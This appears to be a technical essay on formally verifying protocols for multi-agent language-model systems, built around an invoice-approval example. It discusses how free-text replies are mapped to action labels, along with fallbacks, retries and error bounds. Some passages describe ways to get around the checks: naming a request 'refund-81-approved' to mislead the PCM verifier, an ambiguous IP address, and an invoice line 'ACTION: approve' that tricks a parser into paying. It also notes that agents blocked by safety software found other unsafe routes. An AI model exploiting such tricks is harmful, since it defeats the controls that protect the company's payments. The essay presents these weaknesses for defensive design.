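A model can handle both kinds of claim by having two sets of steps, may steps and must steps. A model state has a may step if at least one of the real states merged into it can take that step, and a must step only if all of them can. *An abstraction-refinement framework for multi-agent systems* (Ball and Kupferman, 2006) gives every agent both sets, one that gives it more power than it really has and one that gives it less. Luo uses a similar pair of graphs to test whether merging has added or hidden any behaviour. It has done neither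 if every reachable state has a counterpart and the two graphs are identical.

With two sets of steps, a model checker can return three verdicts. For the claim that φ holds after the next step, whichever step that is, *Multi-Valued Verification of Strategic Ability* (2023) gives these rules:

```
true      if every may step leads to a state where φ is true
false     if some must step leads to a state where φ is false
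unknown   otherwise
```

The verdict on a claim that a group can achieve something is true if the group can succeed using only its must steps against opponents who have all their may steps. The verdict is false if the group fails even with all its may steps against opponents limited to their must steps. Otherwise it is unknown. In the model without amounts, B's approve is a may step but not a must step, so the verdict on whether A and B can get an invoice paid is unknown. Splitting the state at $100,000 makes the verdict true for small invoices and false for large ones.

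de Alfaro, Godefroid and Jagadeesan, in *Three-Valued Abstractions of Games*, reduce the number of unknowns by letting a must step lead to a set of states. In the model that merges n = 0 and n = 1, an approval can lead to "fewer than two" or to "at least two", so neither is a certain destination. The pair is, though, and any claim that holds in both states therefore holds after the approval.

In *Scalable Verification of Strategy Logic through Three-valued Abstraction*, Belardinelli, Ferrando and colleagues (2023) prove that a formula found true or false in the merged model has the same truth value in the original. If the verdict is unknown, the formula could be either true or false in the original. Their proof covers Strategy Logic, which is more expressive than ATL and can state, for instance, that no agent would gain by changing its strategy while the others keep theirs.

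They tested the method on a scheduler that must never give two processes access to a computer's processor at once. With three processes, checking took more than 45 minutes on the original model and about a tenth of a second on the merged one. With nine processes, the original model had 2,817 states and the check reached its three-hour limit. The merged model had 12 states and took 18 minutes to build and under 30 seconds to check. On 10,000 randomly generated formulas about the scheduler, the tool returned a definite verdict in 83% of cases.

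That percentage may not hold for the formulas that people care about. The tool also built each merged model from the complete original, which is missing for language models. At ten processes, the original no longer fitted in memory. *Model Checking and Abstraction* (Clarke, Grumberg and Long, 1994) had avoided this step by deriving the abstract model directly from a program's text. B's weights contain no comparable text, so its must steps have to come from the surrounding software, such as a rule about which actions B may take, or from assumptions.

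Even so, the third verdict, "unknown", suits the payment system well. The paid state of the seventeen-state model merges real states in which B agreed without conditions with others in which B was still waiting for the lawyers. Whether B agreed without conditions is therefore unknown in that state, so the verdict on "no payment unless both approvers agreed without conditions" is also unknown. The verdict on "no payment unless both replies were labelled approve" is true.

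## What do verified protocols for language-model agents assume about this step?

Recent systems prove statements about language-model agents such as "no payment is made unless both replies were labelled approve". The systems differ mainly in who picks the label and what the software checks about it.

### Calls that return the right type

Bollig, Függer and Nowak (2026), in *Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts*, present ZipperGen, a language in which a developer writes the whole exchange between several agents as one program. Slightly simplified, the payment example might look like this:

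```
act A : vote = decide(invoice)
act B : vote = decide(invoice)
msg A(vote) -> Payer(vote_a)
msg B(vote) -> Payer(vote_b)
if (vote_a = approve and vote_b = approve)@Payer then {
    act Payer : receipt = pay(invoice)
} else { }
```

Each "act" line is a computation inside one agent, such as a call to a language model, a tool call or a question to a person. "@Payer" means that the payer alone chooses the branch. ZipperGen splits the text into a separate program for each agent. If a branch contains steps for other agents, the choosing agent also sends them a control message. For example, if A tosses a coin until it gets tails and B must do one step per toss, B needs a message from A to stop at the right time, because B has no access to the results of the tosses.

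Bollig and colleagues prove that the resulting programs never deadlock, meaning that every partial run can be extended to a complete one. They checked the proof in Lean. It applies to every workflow that passes ZipperGen's type rules, so the developer doesn't need a model checker.

The proof treats "decide" as opaque. Bollig and colleagues assume that the call returns a value that fits the variable "vote", and this assumption covers the whole action map. If "vote" has the type {approve, reject, revise}, something inside "decide" must turn "Approved once legal signs off" into one of the three. If "vote" can be any string, the sentence is already a valid value, but the payer's comparison with "approve" fails and the invoice stays unpaid. The theorem holds either way. A run in the formal model records which call took place and which branch followed, but not the value the call returned, so a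 misreading can neither break deadlock freedom nor show up in the proof.

The tool by Gross and colleagues can substitute a default action when a reply yields no value of the right type, but ZipperGen's formal model has no step for such a reply. The model also covers only finite runs. If B's language model never answers, the run doesn't count as a deadlock, because it could still continue with an answer from B. Bollig and colleagues leave calls that never return to future work.

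Their main example is a protocol for medical diagnosis:

1. A user sends a patient's notes and a possible diagnosis, such as sepsis, to two language models.
2. Each model returns a verdict and a reason without seeing the other's.
3. The second model sends its verdict to the first, where an ordinary function compares the two.
4. While the verdicts differ and rounds remain, the models exchange verdicts and reasons, and each reconsiders. The first model's program decides whether there is another round and informs the second.
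5. If the verdicts agree at the end, the user receives the shared verdict. Otherwise the user receives "unknown".

The theorem proves deadlock freedom but doesn't cover the limit on the number of rounds, which follows from the ordinary functions that count them. The protocol also assumes that each verdict fits its declared type.

"Unknown" is a sensible result when the verdicts differ, but it doesn't protect against misreading. Suppose the second model writes "Sepsis is unlikely, though I can't exclude it", and the call returns a yes. If the first model also said yes, the comparison succeeds at once, and the user is told that both models agree on a diagnosis that only one gave. The opposite error, misreading a yes as a no, leads to extra rounds and perhaps an unnecessary "unknown".

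### Labels that the sender picks

In *TraceFix* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026), the sending agent chooses the label, as in KQML and FIPA ACL. The language model Claude Opus 4.6 reads a task description and lists the agents, their shared resources and the channels between them. Each channel has a fixed vocabulary of labels. In a drug-discovery task, for example, the regulatory specialist may send the project director either "approval" or "conditional_approval". The payment alphabet has no symbol for conditional approval.

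Opus 4.6 then writes a program for each agent in PlusCal, a notation for concurrent algorithms. Where an agent could decide either way, the program contains an either/or, and the model checker TLC explores both branches under every order in which the other agents might act.

This can expose errors that depend on an uncommon reply. In a task about writing a survey paper, the first version of the protocol let the data analyst finish after serving each researcher once. If the reviewer then told a researcher to revise, the researcher asked for new figures and waited forever. TLC found this deadlock in a 97-step run, but tests in which the reviewer always accepted would have missed it. After two repairs, the protocol passed a check of 7.7 million states. All 48 tasks in the benchmark eventually passed, 30 at the first attempt.

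The check covers deadlocks, exclusive access to shared resources, and whether agents release their locks and empty their channels before they finish. It assumes that each channel holds a limited number of waiting messages, three by default. Xia and colleagues don't require every run to end, because a reviewer may legitimately keep rejecting.

At run time, each agent's PlusCal program is included in its prompt. A monitor examines every message before delivery and rejects it if the channel doesn't exist or the label isn't in the channel's vocabulary. It doesn't check whether the label matches what the agent concluded, or whether the verified program allows that step at that point. If the specialist decides that approval should depend on one more trial but sends "approval", the monitor accepts the message.

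Xia and colleagues measured the effect by running the 48 tasks under four arrangements, with two language models, three levels of injected faults and three repetitions, for 3,456 runs in total. The table gives the results for GPT-5 mini, with 432 runs per arrangement. In a livelock, agents keep acting without making progress.

| Arrangement | Deadlock or livelock | All objectives met |
|---|---|---|
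| Verified protocol in the prompts, with monitor | 8.8% | 81.5% |
| Same prompts and tools, without the monitor's checks of channels and labels | 21.1% | 69.7% |
| Shared chat room, without locks or channels | 32.6% | 29.3% |
| Mediator that performs all locking and messaging for the agents | 4.5% | 44.7% |

The first two rows give the cleanest comparison because they differ only in what the monitor checks, whereas the chat room lacks several things at once. The mediator had the fewest deadlocks, but it could not adapt when a tool failed, which left many tasks unfinished.

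Xia and colleagues trace the remaining 8.8% to agents that took steps out of order, not to wrong labels. This is plausible, because the software controls the locks and queues, but the receiving language model decides what to do after it reads a label, so the label is only partly executed. However, these rates would probably not reveal many labelling errors. If the specialist sends "approval" instead of "conditional_approval", the run usually continues, so the error doesn't count as a deadlock. The error might at most lower the completion rate, which also reflects every other cause of failure.

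The monitor rejected 1,354 invalid operations in the 432 runs with GPT-5 mini, about three per run, and 2,350 with the weaker GPT-5 nano. These counts include undeclared channels and resources as well as labels, so they don't give a rate for labels alone.

A separate experiment kept the monitor and compared verified with unverified versions of the protocols on 15 tasks. Verification reduced deadlocks and livelocks from 31.1% of runs to 14.1%. This is good evidence that a proof helps even when nothing forces the agents to follow the proved program. But about one run in seven still got stuck under a protocol that TLC had found free of deadlocks.

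### From the task to the protocol

When a language model writes the protocol, the conversion from text to symbols happens once, before any agent replies. ZipperGen also supports this by letting a planner write a workflow while the system runs. The software checks the workflow's syntax and types before executing it.

Bollig and colleagues tested the planner on the expression (2 − 4) × (2 + 3) + 3/(3 − x), with x equal to 2 or 3. The workflow had to split the calculation among three calculator agents. For x = 3 the last term divides by zero, and the prompt defined the value of the whole expression as 0 in that case. In ten runs, the type checker accepted all of GPT-4.1's workflows at the first attempt, and six gave the right answer. The other four set only the last term to 0 and returned −10. The type checker accepted none of GPT-4.1 mini's first attempts, but with up to eight attempts and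 the error messages in its prompt, the model produced an accepted workflow in all ten runs, and nine were correct. Ten runs are too few to rank the two models. A newer model would probably apply the convention correctly more often, but the type checker would still accept a workflow that returned −10, because −10 and 0 are both valid numbers.

When TLC ran out of time, TraceFix's repairs sometimes simplified an agent's choices or retries until the check finished. The guarantee then holds for the simplified protocol, but Xia and colleagues warn that simplifying can remove behaviour the task required. In the payment example, a repair might make the protocol easier to verify by deleting the branch for conditional approvals.

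*Toward Safe LLM Agents* identifies this translation from requirements to formal descriptions as the bottleneck in the 38 studies it reviews. On one benchmark, language models translated task descriptions into a formal planning language with the right meaning in only 24.8% to 34.2% of cases. Translating a whole task description is much harder than mapping a short reply to one of three symbols, so these rates don't estimate how often an action map fails. The evidence is also thin, and the survey gives its lowest certainty grade to seven of the nine main claims it assesses in the field.

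### Rules for single messages

Albayaydh and Zhao take a lighter approach, which they contrast with model checking. They proved nothing about the reachable states. In the structured versions of their negotiations, agents send messages of three types, "offer", "accept" and "reject_and_exit", each with required fields. A program between the agents checks every message against rules such as these before it delivers it:

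- each offer's turn number is one higher than that of the previous message;
- the shares of a good add up to no more than the whole;
- the deadline never changes.

If a message breaks a rule, the program returns it to the sender. If a message is only suspicious, such as an offer that is worse for the sender than its previous one, the program delivers it with a note attached. An "accept" must name the offer it accepts, which should prevent the earlier error of an agent attaching ACCEPT to its own counter-proposal. However, an agent can still name an offer whose terms it has misunderstood.

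Each condition had thirty negotiations. With fixed message types, every negotiation ended in a deal, whether or not the program checked the rules. The checks made outcomes more consistent for Llama 3.1 8B. The standard deviation of efficiency, the share of the maximum joint value that the two agents achieved, fell from 0.152 to 0.083. For Llama 4 Scout it fell from 0.066 to 0.058, which could be chance. With the checks, average efficiency was 0.78 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.83 for Llama 4 Scout. An even split of everything would have given 0.75, so the agents missed much of what they could have gained by trading, even though they followed the rules.

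The auction is a clearer example of how little a valid symbol establishes. Its rules make it optimal for bidders to bid what the item is worth to them. Llama 4 Scout's winning bid was truthful in all 30 auctions and Llama 3.1's in only one, although both models used the same message format under the same checks. The incentive theorem assumes that bidders are rational, which checking messages against a schema doesn't ensure.

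Checks on single steps can also fail to protect the task as a whole. In a study described in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, safety software blocked 94% of unsafe actions by agents that carry out transactions with tools. But in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes.

### Evidence in place of a reading

Some messages report facts. If B writes "Legal signed off this morning", the payer's action map has to recognise the claim, and the payer then has only B's word for it. Ghosh (2026), in *PCM*, replaces the reading of such claims with attached evidence. (PCM stands for proof-carrying messages.)

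In PCM, a separate service that the agent can't control logs the agent's tool calls and any human approvals. When the agent makes a claim, it attaches the relevant records and a cryptographic proof that they are in the log. The receiver's software then marks the claim as proven, unproven or failed. It never marks a claim as proven based only on the agent's own report of a result. PCM supports only four types of claim: that a test suite passed, that a named person approved something, that the agent reached a certain internet host, and that it wrote a certain file.

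In the payment example, a lawyer would approve through the service and B would attach the record, so the payer wouldn't have to interpret B's sentence about legal. The payer would still have to interpret B's own vote, because a PCM approval claim requires a human approver and B is a language model.

Even structured evidence can be misinterpreted. Agents name their own calls, so an agent could name a request to read a file "refund-81-approved" and get a person to approve it. An early draft of PCM accepted that approval as proof that the person had approved "refund-81-approved". A later version linked the approval to the actual request but left the receiver to compare the amounts, and a receiver that relied on the verdict alone accepted a $5 approval for a $50 refund. Ghosh then added an option that makes the software compare the approval with the current request. A request that requires an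 approval now counts as fully proven only with this option.

Different programs can also interpret the same field differently. Under PCM's rules, the address 0127.0.0.1 meant 87.0.0.1, but macOS connected to 127.0.0.1, so an agent could prove that it had reached a host it never contacted. PCM now treats such ambiguous addresses as unproven, much as Amazon's service withholds approval when its translations disagree.

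Ghosh gives pen-and-paper proofs of several security properties. One is that, when the comparison is switched on, a proven approval came from the named person and covered either this request or the terms of the permission under which the agent sent it. The proofs assume that the logging service is honest and keeps its keys secret, so they rely on trust in the service rather than in the agent.

In a test with 712 false messages of 16 kinds, PCM fully accepted 10 (1.4%). All ten cited evidence that had once been true. In five of them, a test suite had passed, then failed after someone changed the code, and the agent cited the earlier pass. A lawyer's sign-off could become outdated in the same way if the invoice changes afterwards. The 1.4% rate depends on the mix of false messages that Ghosh chose, so it doesn't predict how often real agents would get a false claim accepted. Plain A2A accepted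 all 712, but it is a weak baseline because it doesn't check such claims.

### Bugs at the edge of verified systems

Ordinary verified software has the same kind of boundary. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three systems with machine-checked proofs. These systems keep copies of data consistent across several computers. The researchers spent more than eight months looking for errors in the protocols and found none, but they found 16 bugs elsewhere: 11 in the shim layer (which connects the verified code to the network and disk), 3 in the verification tools and 2 in the specifications.

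Two bugs in Verdi closely resemble a faulty action map. In the first, the server treated the result of one network read as a client's whole request, so it crashed when only part had arrived. In the second, a client could put a line break and a second command inside the name of a data item. The server executed that command, and later requests returned the wrong values.

A parser that searches for a fixed line also has the second weakness. Suppose an invoice contains the line "ACTION: approve", and B quotes it while explaining why it refuses to pay. The parser treats the quoted line as an approval, and the payer releases the money. Chapar had a bug similar to the payer's double counting of B's approval. If the network delivered an update twice, the server applied it twice.

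The comparison holds in that a proof can be correct about its formal model while the system fails where unverified code feeds that model. ZipperGen could have ordinary bugs of this kind, because Lean checked its mathematical definitions but the agents run on a Python program that follows them. The study covered only three research prototypes and focused on their source code and specifications, so the split of 11, 3 and 2 may not hold for other systems.

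The Verdi case is a weaker guide to reading free text, because Verdi's requests had a defined format and so a correct reading existed. The fix for the crash was to collect the data until the request was complete, and a developer could in principle verify that code too. "I don't see why not" has no correct reading unless the company defines one. Fonseca and colleagues built a set of testing tools that detects 13 of the 16 bugs. Similar tests would catch many parser errors, but a classifier can pass a long test and still misread some messages.

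In the three systems, the verified code was the code that ran. TraceFix instead gives its verified program to a language model as instructions, and the model may depart from them. The step-order failures in the monitored runs therefore have no counterpart among the 16 bugs, and a perfect action map would not have prevented those failures.

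## What should the model do with a reply that fits no action or several?

Suppose A has approved an invoice and B then sends an empty reply. The seventeen-state model of the payment process has no step for this. The designer has to choose what the software does next and put that choice into the model. The choice affects whether the payer can pay by mistake, whether every invoice gets a decision, and how many states the model checker has to explore.

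### A deadlock that the verified model excludes

Assume that the payer waits until it has a label from each approver, and that B, having replied, waits for a new request.

```
Verified model
  A has approved, no reply from B
     --B: approve-->           both have approved  --payer: pay-->  paid
     --B: reject or revise-->  no payment

Real system, in addition
  A has approved, no reply from B
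     --B: empty reply-->       B has replied, payer has no label
                               (no further step)
```

A model checker can prove that every invoice in the verified model is paid or refused once both approvers have replied. That proof does not carry over to the real system, where the empty reply causes a deadlock. The payer waits for B, B waits for the payer, and the invoice is neither paid nor refused. The safety property still holds because no money moves.

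If the designer adds a step labelled ⊥, the model checker finds the deadlock and reports a run of two steps, A's approve followed by B's ⊥. The designer then has to specify whether the software should take a default action, ask B again, stop and hand the invoice to a person, or keep ⊥ as a fourth label with its own rules.

### The same approver under different fallbacks

Say that B's replies parse as approve 50% of the time and as reject 30% of the time, and that the other 20% give ⊥. If the software repeats the request until something parses, and each attempt is independent of the last, the probability of an approval is

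0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.2² × 0.5 + ... = 0.5 / (1 − 0.2) = 0.625

The table compares this with the other options. The third column assumes that A behaves like B and that the two are independent.

| After an unreadable reply | B approves | Both approve | States in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default to approve | 70% | 49% | 17 |
| Default to reject | 50% | 25% | 17 |
| Retry until a reply parses | 62.5% | 39% | 17 |
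| Retry once, then reject | 60% | 36% | 26 |
| Stop and hand over to a person | 50% | 25% | 18 |
| Keep ⊥ as a label | 50% | 25% | 26 |

So the fallback alone can almost double the share of invoices that the company pays, with no change in what B writes.

A default adds no states, because the software replaces ⊥ before passing the label to the formal model, and the process always moves on. Defaulting to approve is dangerous, but the proof still holds, because the payer pays only when both labels are approve, even if one of them stands for an empty reply. Defaulting to reject is safer here, but not in every system, since a rejection might cancel an order that the company needs.

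An unlimited retry adds a step from "no reply from B" back to the same state. A model checker that ignores probabilities will then report an endless run in which B never gives a readable reply. If the attempts are independent, the chance of n failures in a row is 0.2ⁿ, so the retries end with probability 1. But if B always gives the same reply to the same prompt, an unreadable reply will repeat forever. Limiting the retries removes the endless run but adds a counter to the model. With one retry, each approver can be in five conditions (not yet answered, asked again, or one of three labels), which gives 5² + 1 = 26 states. A second retry raises this to 37.

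Stopping needs only one extra state and is safe wherever doing nothing is safe. *LLM CHESS* (2025) combines it with a limited retry, ending the game when a model has given more than two replies that the software can't parse or play. How much progress a run loses by stopping depends heavily on the model and the task. In *Finding the Move Is Not Winning the Game* (2026), which tests models on Chinese chess, an invalid or missing command can lose the game. In one setting, Qwen 3.7 Max lost 25.5% of its games this way and GPT-5.5 lost none. Qwen still won more games in that setting than most models. In a second setting, which restricted what the models could observe, GPT-5.5 lost 0.6% of its games this way and Mistral Large 3 lost 93.8%.

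One agent's failure can also change the outcome for the others. *MINDGAMES* (2026), an analysis of a competition with 944 submitted agents, found that rankings in a six-player deception game could reflect how well agents survived their opponents' errors as much as how skilled they were.

Keeping ⊥ as a label is probably the best basis for the payment system. It adds nine states to the original model, but the payer's rules can mention ⊥, for example by alerting a person after a day. The model checker can test those rules along with everything else.

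### What retries hide

The figure of 62.5% rests on the assumption that unreadable replies are noise, meaning that B had a clear opinion but the text was garbled. If they are in fact hedged refusals, such as "I'd be more comfortable if someone else looked at this first", B supports only 50% of payments, and the retries turn five-eighths of the hedges into approvals.

Unreadable replies often do carry a meaning of this kind. Of 84,088 replies to yes-or-no questions in *AMEL* (2026), 7.09% could not be reduced to a yes or a no. Two models, Qwen3 30B and Claude Opus 4.6, produced most of these, mostly as long conditional answers that began with phrases like "This depends on". B's "Approved once legal signs off" is the same kind of reply. The rate also differed between experimental conditions, which pure noise would not explain. In *Following the Preference, Missing the Optimum* (2026), a test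 of housing recommendations, one model's share of unreadable replies also varied, from 2.4% to 4.7%, depending on what the prompt revealed about the applicant.

Such differences matter because the overall rate can hide a concentration of hedges in the cases that most need care. Suppose that one invoice in five is doubtful:

| Invoices | Share | approve | reject | ⊥ | approve after retries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
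| Ordinary | 80% | 60% | 35% | 5% | 63% |
| Doubtful | 20% | 10% | 10% | 80% | 50% |
| All | 100% | 50% | 30% | 20% | 61% |

The bottom row has the same 50%, 30% and 20% as before. But on doubtful invoices, the retries raise B's approval rate from 10% to 50%. The software queries B about each one five times on average, and the first readable answer is a yes half the time. A company that monitors only the total would see 61% approvals and miss this increase.

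Dropping unreadable replies from a data set has the same effect as retrying independently, since both divide each action's share of replies by the share that parsed. Studies that compared several treatments therefore give an idea of how much the choice matters. In *MIRROR* (2026), one error measure fell by 72.9% between two conditions when the analysis left out missing replies, but by 55.5% when it counted them as wrong. About 28% of replies were missing in parts of that experiment because calls to the models had failed. The choice mattered less in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), where seven models judged whether answers were correct and 5.8% of the judgments didn't parse. Counting these as positive, counting them as negative or dropping them changed a model's error rate by at most 0.061, and by less than 0.02 for five of the seven.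 A designer can run the same comparison on a log of B's replies before choosing a fallback.

Retries are often not independent either. *Feedback That Backfires in Games* (Gumaan, 2026) studied eight small models, with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, in Sokoban, Connect Four and Othello. After a failed move, agent software usually adds the move and an error message to the conversation and asks again. On average, this record made the failed move more likely, by a factor of about four per token. The effect appeared for illegal moves but not for legal moves that lose, and it was reversed in one model, Llama 3.2 1B.

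Gumaan also found that the result depends on how likely the move was beforehand. Moves that a model was about to play became less likely, but a model that always chose its most probable token still repeated 38% of them. An instruction not to repeat the move had no effect. Starting over without any record of the failure led to the most repetition, as expected, since a model that always picks the most probable token gives the same answer to the same prompt. Frontier models may well handle error messages better, but the experiment is a good reason to measure the success rate of second attempts instead of assuming it equals that of first attempts.

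### A zero that may come from the default action

The taxi experiment by Gross and colleagues shows how a verified probability can depend on a fallback. They tested five small models on three tasks, and the tool finished within five hours for fourteen of the fifteen combinations. Only one of those fourteen, DeepSeek-R1's taxi run, contained faulty actions. It had two faulty actions in six states, and its probability of running out of fuel was 0.

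The Markov chain for that run had six transitions, so each state has one successor and the taxi must end up in a loop. According to a later description of the environment, every action outside the gas station uses a unit of fuel. If the 2025 version had the same rule, a loop that never empties the tank must include the gas station. If the tool asked the model once per state, two of the six decisions were the default action.

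The default action, rather than the language model, may therefore have taken the taxi to the gas station or kept it there. But both faulty replies may have come in states where any move would have been safe. Gross and colleagues don't name the default action or the states in which the parser used it, and those two facts would largely settle the question.

A stronger test would replace the default with a free choice. The tool extends an earlier one, described in *COOL-MC* by Gross, Jansen and colleagues (2022), that can handle policies selecting several actions in one state. The result is an MDP instead of a Markov chain, and Storm computes the lowest and highest probability over all the choices left open. This feature was originally used to find out what happens when a taxi has an imprecise fuel gauge, and the tool's documentation, *MC PIA*, gives the pair of queries for fuel levels between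 4 and 10. For the 2025 experiment, the tool would allow every available action in the two faulty states. The published zero would depend on the default only if the highest probability of running out of fuel rose above 0. The tool would have to query the language model in any new states this makes reachable, but the original run took only 34 seconds.

Even without a fallback, a zero probability of an unsafe outcome can be weak evidence of safety, because the agent may reach only a few states. On the frozen lake, Mistral 7B gave only valid replies and never fell into the water, but its chain had only four states. The shortest path to the goal passes through seven, so it never reached the goal. A default such as "stay where you are" would produce the same kind of zero.

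Results with newer models are scarce. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* reports that none of the studies it includes applies this kind of probabilistic model checking to the plans of language-model agents. In the closest successor, *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (Gross, 2026), DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K3.1-Pro write the numerical weights of a small neural network that chooses the actions in their place. On the frozen lake, the stock market and a harder taxi task with passengers, the networks reached the best possible probability in all 18 runs.

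In this version, if the network picks an unavailable action, the tool falls back to the first available one in alphabetical order, and the language model's prompt includes this rule. This is convenient for a benchmark, but alphabetical order has nothing to do with safety. In the payment example, the rule would turn every unreadable reply into "approve".

The rule may also have improved some of the results. Two of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's first taxi networks picked an optimal action in only 39% of states, yet completed both jobs with probability 1. Gross attributes this to wrong choices in states that don't affect the outcome. But the 39% figure counts every unavailable action as wrong, while the model checker uses the action that replaces it, so a lucky replacement could explain part of the gap. Gross's error counts include malformed answers but not these replacements.

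Malformed answers were common, mostly because a matrix had slightly too many or too few rows. This affected 32 of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 67 answers and 8 of Kimi-K3.1-Pro's 28. The software added the error to the prompt and queried the model again, up to twice. If the model never produced a valid first network, the software would stop instead of continuing with random weights, but this never happened. Retrying is harmless here because the error is in the matrix's size, such as 33 rows instead of 32, so a retry doesn't push the model to replace a hedged opinion with a definite one. Storm also checks the finished network.

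### Counting the fallbacks

Chattopadhayay and Halder's system, the Belief-State Engine, calculates how likely each hidden state is and gives the language model only those probabilities. Its parser accepts only a line with "ACTION:" followed by the exact name of an action. They treat the fallback rate as one of their main metrics, so that retries can't improve the results unnoticed.

After a ⊥, the software queries GPT-4o once more before it takes its default. The first request uses temperature 0.3, which leaves some randomness, and the second uses temperature 0, where GPT-4o picks the most probable token at each step. The second reply is therefore nearly deterministic for a given set of token probabilities, so a formal model needs a separate distribution for it and can't use the formula for independent retries.

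In the tiger problem, listening again is a sensible default because it loses 1 point, while opening the wrong door loses 100. But this default could also have inflated the Belief-State Engine's results. The engine succeeded in 38 of 40 episodes, compared with 32 for two simpler agents, and Chattopadhayay and Halder attribute this to listening before opening a door. If some of that listening had come from the default, the default would explain part of the engine's advantage.

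Their result tables list calls to the language model but not fallbacks. For this task, the system made an average of 2.45 calls per episode, 1.45 to listen and one to open a door. That leaves none for retries, so the default was evidently never used.

In the second task, the agent scans and attacks six computers over 30 steps, with an average of 32.7 calls per episode. If every step took one call and only retries added more, about 9% of first replies were unreadable. We can't tell from the number of calls how many second replies failed too. The default action is also uncertain, because the main text gives it as "no-op-scan", which is not on the list of actions, while an appendix gives it as "wait". Anyone modeling this system formally would have to find out which one the software uses.

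### Replies with several possible readings

"Approved, but split it over two invoices and correct the date" has the opposite problem, since it fits both approve and revise. Instead of picking one, the action map can return the set of all plausible symbols:

O : Σ* → sets of symbols from Act

A clear approval gives {approve}, and the reply about two invoices gives {approve, revise}. If an empty reply could mean any of the three answers, ⊥ becomes {approve, reject, revise}. Sets don't help with "Approved once legal signs off", which fits no symbol.

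The model checker explores every member of the set. In the seventeen-state model, this changes nothing, because the checker already tries all three labels for each approver. A Markov chain, however, becomes an MDP, as with the two faulty states of the taxi, and each probability becomes a range. If the 20% of B's replies that are unreadable could mean anything, B approves between 50% and 70% of invoices, and the company pays between 25% and 49% of them.

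These are the figures for the two defaults, because in such a small model the worst case is always the same default. In a larger model, the worst reading can differ from state to state, so the range can extend beyond the results of using any one default throughout. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026), a study of how models update probabilities, handles missing data similarly. It requests an answer once more if the first is unreadable, and records it as missing if the second is too. It then checks whether the conclusion still holds when each missing value is the least favourable one possible.

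If the right reading is missing from a set, the true probability can lie outside the range, so statistical methods that guarantee how often a set contains the right reading are useful. A map that always returned all three symbols would never miss the right one if it was among them, but the checker could then prove almost nothing about progress.

The checker can follow several readings at once, but the payer must either pay or not. The cautious rule is to pay only if both approvers' sets are exactly {approve}. If the model stores the sets, each approver has seven possible labels in addition to "no reply yet", so the number of states rises from 17 to 65. Ten symbols would give 1,023 possible sets, and a designer would keep only those that occur.

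### Asking what the reply meant

The software can also ask B for clarification. Unlike a retry, this request specifies what was unclear. FIPA's not-understood message had this function in older agent languages. For the reply about two invoices, a good question would be "Should we pay this invoice as it stands, or wait for the corrected ones?"

A badly worded follow-up question introduces the same bias as retries. "Do you approve, yes or no?" invites B to drop the requested changes, or a condition if it had set one. Sometimes the agent lacks the information it needs to answer. In *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet declined to call someone good or bad because it had too little to go on. Repeating the question would not have supplied the missing information. If B hesitates because it doesn't know whether legal has signed off, the useful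 response is to tell B whether it has.

In Gumaan's experiments, describing the failure without quoting the failed move removed most of the unwanted effect on average, though not for every model. A clarification request might likewise work better if it describes the problem without repeating B's sentence, but nobody seems to have tested this on approvals.

Asking for clarification adds a state to the formal model in which the question is open. If the software asks each approver at most one question and records ⊥ when the second reply is also unclear, the payment model has 6² + 1 = 37 states. B might not answer the question either, which would bring back the original deadlock. The software therefore needs a time limit, after which it records ⊥ and passes the invoice to a person. The formal model can treat this step as guaranteed because it depends on a clock rather than on B.

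## How much does a small labelling error change a verified result?

Suppose a proof establishes that a company pays only when a classifier has labelled both approvers' replies "approve". The company could still pay without both approvals, because the classifier can mislabel a reply. Even a good classifier makes such errors often enough to be noticeable.

Suppose each approver approves 60% of requests, independently of the other. The classifier misses 5% of real approvals and gives the label approve to 2% of all other replies. If its errors on the two replies are also independent, the calculation is short:

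```
label approve, per approver         0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.02 = 0.578
label approve and real approval     0.6 × 0.95              = 0.570

payment                             0.578²                  = 0.3341
payment with two real approvals     0.570²                  = 0.3249
payment without them                0.3341 − 0.3249         = 0.0092
```

The company wrongly pays 0.92% of all requests, and about one payment in 36 lacks a real approval. Over 100 requests, the probability of at least one wrong payment is 1 − (1 − 0.0092)¹⁰⁰, or about 60%. A model that treats labels as approvals gives zero wrong payments.

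In 99% of these cases, one approver did approve and the classifier misread the other. Requiring a second approver therefore gives little protection against misreading, because one real approval is common and a single error can supply the other. Halving the 2% rate halves the number of wrong payments. Removing all missed approvals would slightly increase wrong payments, from 0.92% to 0.97% of requests, because there would be more recorded real approvals that could be paired with a false one.

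### Errors that build up over a run

Errors accumulate when an approver answers several times about the same invoice. Say A has approved and doesn't need to answer again, while B asks for changes in each of three rounds, after which the software stops. With perfect labels, the company never pays. With a 2% chance in each round of mislabelling B's request as approval, it pays with probability 1 − 0.98³, or 5.9%.

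Bian and Abate (2017), in *On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence*, prove a general limit of this form. If two Markov chains can match each other's steps to within a probability ε, then the probability of any event in the first k steps differs between them by at most

1 − (1 − ε)^k ≤ kε

They also show that no smaller limit works for all chains. In B's three rounds, for example, where ε = 0.02 and k = 3, the error equals the limit.

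Some protocols have no fixed number of rounds. Suppose the invoice's author gives up with probability 20% after each request for changes and otherwise sends a corrected version. Without misreadings, the exchange lasts five rounds on average. For runs like this, Spork, Baier and colleagues (2024), in *A Spectrum of Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulations*, discuss a limit of ε times the expected number of steps, here 0.02 × 5 = 10%. The actual probability of a wrong payment is

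0.02 / (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.2) = 9.3%

If the author never gives up, the expected number of steps is infinite and the limit is useless. This is correct, because the classifier will eventually misread B and the company will pay with probability 1. Capping the number of rounds, which earlier removed an endless run from the model, also limits the effect of labelling errors.

### Misreadings that happen together

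The 0.92% figure assumes that labelling errors are independent. But if A and B run on the same language model, they may well refuse in the same words. If they do, a deterministic classifier gives both refusals the same label, so the chance of misreading both is 2% rather than 0.04% (0.02²).

The effect of a labelling error depends on how often the approvers agree. The table shows the share of requests that the company wrongly pays. "Identical votes" means that A and B always make the same decision. "Shared misreadings" means that their refusals always have the same wording.

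| | Independent misreadings | Shared misreadings |
|---|---|---|
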